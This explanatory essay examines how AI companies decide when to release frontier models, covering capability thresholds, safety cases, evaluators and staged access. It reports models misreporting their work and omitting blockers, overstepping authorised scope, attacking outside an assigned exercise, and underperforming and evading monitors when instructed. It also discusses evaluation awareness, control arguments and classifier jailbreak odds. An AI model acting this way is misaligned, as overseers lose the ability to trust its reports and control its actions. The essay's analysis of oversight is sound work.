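If a company cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it can treat the model as if it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it said it could not clearly rule this out, although it had done so for all its earlier models. It therefore applied the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, which included classifiers to block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic introduced the protections and the model on the same day, with no public sign of a delay.

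OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. It treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. A High rating required safeguards before release, so OpenAI added monitoring for dangerous biological requests and trained the model to refuse them. Again there was no obvious delay, but OpenAI had expected to reach the threshold. It says it set out its plans for stronger biological safeguards in June, the month before the release.

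GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in hacking ability. When OpenAI released it in February 2026, the company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, but applied the classification as a precaution. The classification led to more monitoring and a programme through which security professionals could apply for access to more of the model's abilities. Paying ChatGPT users got the model immediately, but developers who wanted to build it into their own products had to wait while OpenAI worked out how to offer that access safely.

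These classifications caused little delay because the companies had most of the protections ready. A safety margin is supposed to make this possible, but it also makes the three cases weak evidence of what a company would do if it reached a threshold with nothing prepared.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI was less ready for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

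Because Critical applies during development, OpenAI had to change how its own staff used Astra. The changes it lists are isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. The company already required monitoring whenever it trained or tested models of this class with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools from 7 August. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

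OpenAI meanwhile tried to resolve its doubt by testing Astra further. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

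On 1 September OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level. The last step still required judgement, because one browser and one operating system are not literally "many" systems, and in this case OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but it doesn't say how much earlier it would otherwise have released the model. The delay was not due only to the classification, because OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. It released Astra on 3 September, at first restricting the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

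The definite finding came only two days before the release, after OpenAI had spent almost four weeks strengthening its protections. If it had waited for proof, it would have continued developing Astra under weaker controls for most of August. The finding also shows that the precaution was justified in this case. The three earlier classifications have no comparable check unless the companies retest those models with better methods.

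### When the old tests stop working

OpenAI replaced a saturated hacking test with expert assessment and tests that use newer flaws. This approach works as long as people can find harder tasks that are quick enough to run, which is more difficult when the threshold describes a whole job.

One of Anthropic's thresholds in early 2026 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had saturated most of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied largely on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants thought better tools would let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

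The 16 staff members had used the model for real work, which gave them information that no benchmark provides. But even if they were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed with them (at 95% confidence, since $1-0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17$). A larger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely, but the staff could still all be wrong in the same way.

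People can misjudge how much AI helps, even with their own work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them about 19% slower. Those tools are now out of date, and the programmers overrated AI, which would be the less dangerous mistake in a safety survey. Still, the trial is a good reason to check impressions against timed work where possible.

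Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next, which concerns help with novel weapons. It has to rely on safeguards for the first threshold, but for the second it still has to show that the model lacks an ability, and that evidence is harder to obtain. Researchers can ask volunteers to perform a known laboratory procedure and see whether they succeed, but they can't safely ask experts to invent a new weapon and test whether it works. Instead, they have to rely on partial tasks and on specialists' opinions of what the model proposes.

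### Whether a missed requirement stops the company

A threshold constrains a company only if there are consequences when its protections aren't good enough. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing in that situation. Its February 2026 policy dropped the unconditional commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

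The condition guards against falling behind a less careful competitor. But if three companies with models of nearly equal ability all adopt it, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three believe their safeguards are inadequate. American AI companies are usually no more than a few months apart, so the condition could often excuse a company from pausing. A company can still choose to be cautious, as Anthropic did when it later delayed pretraining.

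OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a related exception that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Those conditions are useful, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

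### Safety cases and their assumptions

A threshold reduces a complicated judgement to one question, whether the model is above or below a line. In a safety case, the company explains its answer so that others can look for mistakes in the reasoning. It starts with a precise claim, argues for it with evidence for each step, and states the assumptions the argument depends on.

Suppose the company wants to show that its coding model cannot break into a well-defended corporate network by itself. (This would not have worked for Astra, but it might for a weaker model.)

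| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | The model cannot break into a well-defended corporate network without human help |
| **Argument** | Any such break-in requires the model to gain a first foothold, and the model cannot do this |
| **Evidence** | The model failed in all 300 attempts on simulated networks, with its refusals removed and the best available tools |
| **Assumptions** | A real network is at least as hard to enter as the simulated ones; better tools would not change the result; the model was trying |

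By the $3/n$ rule, 300 failures put the model's success rate in these tests below about 1%. This bound doesn't show whether the argument's three assumptions are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is $0.9^3$, or about 73%. That leaves about a 27% chance that at least one is false. The model might still be harmless in that case, but the company would not have shown it. Better evidence for the weakest assumption would help much more than another 3,000 attempts.

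Barnett and Thiergart want the law to require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them and let outside experts review the justification. They say development should stop if the experts find the justification inadequate. They also list several conditions that must hold before a failed test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators must have considered every relevant way of causing harm and brought out the model's full ability. The test must also measure a necessary step in the dangerous task, so that a model that fails the test can't do the task.

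They think that a company might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, because evaluators can give themselves more access and better tools than an ordinary attacker would have. They don't see how anyone could currently justify them for a model acting by itself. Such a model might find a method no human would think of, or deliberately fail the test.

OpenAI's results with Astra support the second worry. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests and evade its monitors, the model could do so undetected. This is not evidence that Astra does so unprompted. But a developer who assumes that a model is trying its best in tests can no longer justify that assumption by saying that the monitors would have noticed if it were not.

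Barnett and Thiergart's rule would therefore rule out this kind of argument for many advanced models, but a developer could use a different one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also describes control arguments (that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability to cause it) and alignment arguments (that the model is unlikely to attempt it). According to Transformer, evaluators test a control argument by assuming that the model is trying to defeat the safety measures and having people play its part to look for strategies that would succeed. This avoids having to prove that the model can't do something, but a clever model might find a strategy that the people missed.

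Companies are only beginning to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this training, not internal use or release. A company could therefore follow all of them without having a safety case for releasing the finished model.

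### How the companies' rules scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion.

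The 12 companies scored poorly on the points that decide hard cases. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero for committing to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed. On major decisions such as pausing development, companies tended to write that they "may consider" acting, which lets them release a model or hold it back without breaking their own rules.

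These scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, and took their standard from an earlier proposal whose lead author was one of them, so another group might have chosen different criteria. The study also came out before Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. But even if one gives the percentages little weight, the missing measurements are a serious problem, because nobody can check a company's decision against a limit it never stated.

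Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague commitments are harder to violate than precise ones, so the law may give developers a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

### Judgement under commercial pressure

Every method described here requires people to decide what the evidence means, and at AI companies those people usually benefit from a release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If the results are ambiguous and a competitor is about to release a model, even an honest manager may find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

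A company could widen its safety margin to allow for this bias. If pressure leads evaluators to rate a model's ability a quarter lower than they otherwise would, the trigger in the earlier example should fall from one third of the dangerous level to one quarter. But nobody knows how large the bias is, and the people who would choose the correction have the same bias.

Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly put their own models in a stricter class without proof that the models belonged there, which shows that commercial pressure doesn't always determine the classification. But all four models still went on sale, mostly without much delay, so the companies gave up far less than they would have by abandoning a release. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a company will give up a product.

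Requiring evidence that a model is below the threshold also limits the harm from bias. A manager who wants to release the model must then convince others with evidence that the model lacks the capability, or accept the stronger protections, whereas under the permissive rule the manager only has to find the evidence of danger unconvincing.

Writing the criteria before the results arrive should also help, but companies can rewrite them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework just as its models reached the framework's highest level. A revision doesn't necessarily weaken the rules. A critic had written in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold for hacking "sounds extremely high", and Astra reached it about 17 months after OpenAI's 2025 update. OpenAI therefore had good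 reason to write new rules for capabilities beyond that threshold. Publishing a list of changes, with reasons, would let outsiders see which requirements had become weaker.

Independent assessors are a more direct answer. In November 2026 OpenAI started a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors still depend on OpenAI for access, so they are less independent than a regulator with legal powers. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Common standards would make it harder for one company to lower its requirements unnoticed, but the three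 competitors could also agree on standards that suit them all.

Companies could estimate how far pressure distorts their judgement. Before each release, staff and outside assessors would separately write down the probability that the model had crossed each threshold, and the company would compare their answers with later test results. If staff estimates were consistently lower than both the outsiders' estimates and the later results, the company would know roughly how much to correct them. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 was well suited to this because it asked what the model could do within three months.

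## Release criteria based on safeguards, behaviour and limited access

A company that cannot measure how dangerous its model is can still assume that it is very dangerous and test whether its safeguards would be enough. It can also check whether the model behaves at least as well as the one it replaces, or give the model only to people it trusts. The company with the new coding model could do any of these without waiting for its laboratory study.

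### Assuming the model is dangerous

A company that uses safeguards as its release criterion assumes that its model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, instead of testing whether it could. It then pays specialists to try to get that help from the version it plans to sell, with the refusals, the misuse classifier and the account checks all switched on. The test doesn't require anyone to grow a virus, because the specialists only need to find out whether the safeguards block forbidden answers.

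AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so the company can't require safeguards that block every attack. It has to decide how much effort an attack should take. Suppose the classifier stops 99% of harmful requests and an attacker can try 100 different wordings. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Closing an account after three blocked requests cuts the chance to about 3% per account, but opening 20 accounts raises it to about 45%. The company should therefore let its specialists open extra accounts too.

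The criterion also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise the company could pass its own test by blocking almost every question about biology. Suppose customers send 100 million requests a day, and 100 of them are attempts to make a weapon. If a classifier catches 99 of those 100 but also blocks one harmless request in 1,000, it wrongly blocks about 100,000 requests a day.

Anthropic seems to have applied this criterion in autumn 2026. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. The passage doesn't name the models or specify the standard.

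Both decisions are separate from the six-week delay of pretraining that Anthropic announced in the same essay.

| Decision | What Anthropic held back | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause in general release** | Some new frontier models, from the public | Better misuse classifiers |
| **Limit on internal deployment** | Full use of one model by its own staff | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls |
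| **Delay of pretraining** | A model that did not exist yet | Better security for the weights and better alignment, in January at the earliest |

Like Johnson, Nolan confused the pretraining delay with a pause in release, writing that Anthropic was "pumping the brakes on the release of its next AI model", although the six weeks applied to its training. The work Anthropic describes for the delay also differs from release safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These measures should make the weights harder to steal, but they wouldn't stop a paying customer from asking a released model about pathogens.

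A pause that depends on safeguards gives staff something definite to work on and ends when they succeed. Similarly, Amodei prefers the law he has proposed to a limit on computing power for AI research because, according to Johnson, he thinks the law would give companies a reason to build safer technology.

The criterion's main weakness is that the specialists can only try the attacks they think of, while real attackers can keep looking for others as long as the model is on sale. A pass also applies only to the model tested. While preparing GPT-6.2 Astra for its November 2026 release, OpenAI found that the model resisted jailbreaks less well than before and had to adjust its refusals, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review of OpenAI's safety document. The criterion can't justify publishing open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. It is also much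 harder to apply to a model that might act against its developer without being asked, since the developer would have to test its monitors against the model itself.

### No worse than the last model

A company can also require a new model to behave no worse than its predecessor on a stated set of tests. The company then only needs to know which model misbehaves more often under the same conditions, not how often either would misbehave in the world. The comparison can still be fair if a flaw in a test affects both models equally. People have been using the older model for months, so the company has some idea of what that model's test scores mean in practice.

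OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the closest example. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within "scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News. Jain said the model had missed a bar, but didn't say whether that bar was the previous model's score. But the faults were in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI didn't need to find a new dangerous ability to hold it back.

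Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which Jain meant giving up when a task "hits friction". GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks and 200 run into an obstacle, such as a missing password. The model could finish 150 of these by permitted means, such as using a different file. It could finish the other 50 only by breaking a restriction, for example by borrowing a colleague's login.

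| How the model handles obstacles | Tasks finished | Restrictions broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives up every time** | 800 | 0 |
| **Always finds a way through** | 1,000 | 50 |
| **Uses permitted routes only** | 950 | 0 |

Customers want the model in the last row. But a company that scores only finished tasks will rank the model that breaks rules first, and if it trains on that score, it will get more rule-breaking. If it penalises every broken restriction heavily and gives little credit for persistence, it may end up with the model that gives up. Honest reporting also matters, because the best model leaves 50 tasks unfinished and has to tell the user so, and a model that hides the problem looks as if it had finished them all.

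A company therefore has to test persistence, obedience and honesty separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists separate tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it avoids a forbidden shortcut and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken.

#### How strict the comparison can be

A rule that forbids any decline on any test would block too many releases. Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests on a new model that is exactly as good as the old one, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The company needs to allow some margin, but if it lets each model be 5% worse than the last, the tenth new model could be 63% worse than the original. Comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, as well as with its predecessor, would prevent this drift.

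Comparing a new model with the old one removes the need for an absolute measure of danger, but small declines take many runs to detect, especially when failures are rare. If the old model misreports its work in 2% of runs, the company needs about 3,800 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 3%. For a rise from 0.02% to 0.03%, it needs about 390,000 runs of each.

A strict rule against any decline in honesty would also have blocked OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on 17 November, seven weeks after the company withheld GPT-6.1. In the passages that Zvi quotes, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the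 two models differently, since a small decline on one test is less serious than a failure to stay within authorised limits. But outsiders can judge that decision only if OpenAI publishes how large a decline it will accept.

OpenAI has also let its customers partly decide how the model balances persistence and caution. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. In its guide, OpenAI suggests instructing the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before doing anything destructive. This advice is sensible, but it means a customer's wording can change the behaviour that OpenAI tested.

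#### When the predecessor is a poor standard

Requiring a new model to be no worse than its predecessor could let an unsafe model through, because the predecessor may have been unsafe itself. In AISI's tests before its release, GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack outside its assigned exercise in 12% of runs. A successor with the same rate would meet the requirement.

Equal or even better behaviour can also mean greater harm if the new model is more capable. Suppose it breaks restrictions half as often as the old one but does four times as much damage each time. Its behaviour score improves, but the expected damage doubles. The behaviour criterion therefore can't avoid questions about capability entirely.

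Evaluation awareness makes the comparison less reliable, because a model that recognises more tests may score better without behaving better in use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Zvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but he assumes that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. In AISI's simulations, Astra may have behaved worse because it thought nothing was real.

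Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model on the tests it failed does not necessarily solve the underlying problem. He wanted evidence that an improvement holds in other situations. An outside group could gather that evidence with a second set of tests that the company can't see or train on.

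Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI's decision should not be controversial. He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works well for a fault the company already knows about, but brakes on existing cars also fail occasionally, and a regulator has to decide what failure rate to allow. Baronchelli acknowledged that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. He also pointed out that testing a single AI agent can't always predict how a group of agents will behave, so a model could match its predecessor in every single-agent test and still behave worse in a group.

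### Starting with a small group

A company can offer limited access to a model without first judging whether it is safe overall. It releases the model first to the users who would gain most from it, or whom it could monitor closely. The company with the coding model might choose fifty software firms that maintain widely used programs, because they could use it to fix flaws in those programs before attackers had a similar model.

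Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners from February 2026 until it had stronger safeguards in June. It then released Fable 5 to the public but gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to trusted partners.

The first stage for GPT-6 Astra was much shorter. OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access on 3 September and said in its launch announcement that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get the model "over the coming days". With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI tightened access to the most advanced hacking abilities, which it had never opened to ordinary users. Zvi quotes OpenAI's plan to reduce refusals at launch only for people separately approved for a programme called Daybreak Red, for an approved purpose and with continued monitoring.

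Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to Business Today. A company that restricts access should say what would lead it to widen access, because "when we are ready" would commit it to nothing. Anthropic waited for better safeguards, while OpenAI opened ordinary use within days but required individual approval for the most dangerous abilities.

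A company can calculate roughly how fast to widen access. If customers complete $n$ tasks without a serious failure, the $3/n$ rule gives the highest failure rate still plausible. A company that will accept at most $m$ expected failures in the next stage can then allow about

$$N = \frac{m\,n}{3}$$

tasks in that stage. After 3 million clean tasks, a company willing to risk ten failures could allow 10 million more. If it would accept only three, the next stage could be no larger than everything it had seen so far. This works for accidents in ordinary use, provided that the next customers use the model in much the same way. It doesn't work for misuse, because fifty vetted firms are unlikely to include the person who wants to make a weapon.

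Limits on access can also fail immediately. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A company that relies on restricting access to a short list of users has to protect those users' accounts as well as the model's weights.

The opposite danger is that the restriction never ends. A large bank that gets the model first can repair its software months before a small hospital can, and it may use the model to get ahead of competitors. The developer may have little reason to widen access if its partners pay well or don't want rivals to have the model. The developer could reduce this risk by publishing its rules for selecting partners, reserving places for groups that can't pay, and setting a date by which it must widen access or explain why not.

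Some abilities probably should stay restricted. Few people would want everyone to get a model's full help with dangerous pathogens just because a year had passed without an accident. But a company that decides who can use a restricted ability is in effect issuing licences, and there is a strong case for having someone other than the seller decide who qualifies.

### Who checks the decision

The company applies all three criteria itself, deciding when a classifier is good enough, how large a decline in behaviour is acceptable and which customers it can trust. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

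Anthropic's main answer is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators can follow decisions about building and deploying models and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. In October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

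Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

An earlier METR project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish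 accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing a roadmap for faster progress would be worse.

That is a reasonable defence for a report about how Anthropic speeds up its research, but it would be much weaker for a release decision. An evaluator could publish how many attacks got past a classifier, what share the company had said it would accept and when it made the decision, without telling a competitor how to train a better model.

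Zvi doubts that evaluators are getting what the companies promised. In his response to Amodei's November essay, he calls the commitment excellent but writes that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. He also worries that tests and audits will lack enforcement power, and that a company could write its risk reports to meet a requirement's wording without serving its purpose.

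In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi criticizes OpenAI for giving its four outside assessors far less access than employees have. They are on short pilots, can't read the company's internal chat and may talk only to certain staff. None is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and these could include a model the company has decided not to release. A second Transluce assessment, intended for early 2027, would include information on how test results influence release decisions, so it could be the most useful one for judging release criteria.

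Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. The published terms support much of his complaint, though as a fired employee he may have a grievance.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compared METR's team with the much larger groups of examiners inside big banks. He is probably right about auditing everything Anthropic does, but six people could check whether one classifier met one published standard, which is a far smaller job.

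Evaluators' independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A consulting firm with that much invested in a joint project may hesitate to publish a damaging result. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work.

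Tech Trenches also complains that outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic's delays took place. This applies to the 14-day wait as well as to pretraining, because Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety research. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research is exempt, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

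METR's team might be able to confirm the dates from inside without revealing anything about the model's design. A company could also make its delays easier to verify by registering its plans. Before testing a model, it would give an outside body the planned release date, the tests and the results that would change the date. If it didn't want competitors to see the plan, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document, and release the document later. Anyone could then recompute the code to check that the plan hadn't changed. The company would need to register only one plan per model, since otherwise it could register several and reveal whichever made it look careful. Registration still wouldn't prove that the original date was realistic.

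Even a well-informed evaluator can't stop a release under these arrangements. If METR found that Anthropic had released a model with a classifier below Anthropic's own standard, METR could publish that finding, subject to redactions, and customers and lawmakers would have to decide how to respond. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted, but Congress would first have to pass a law.
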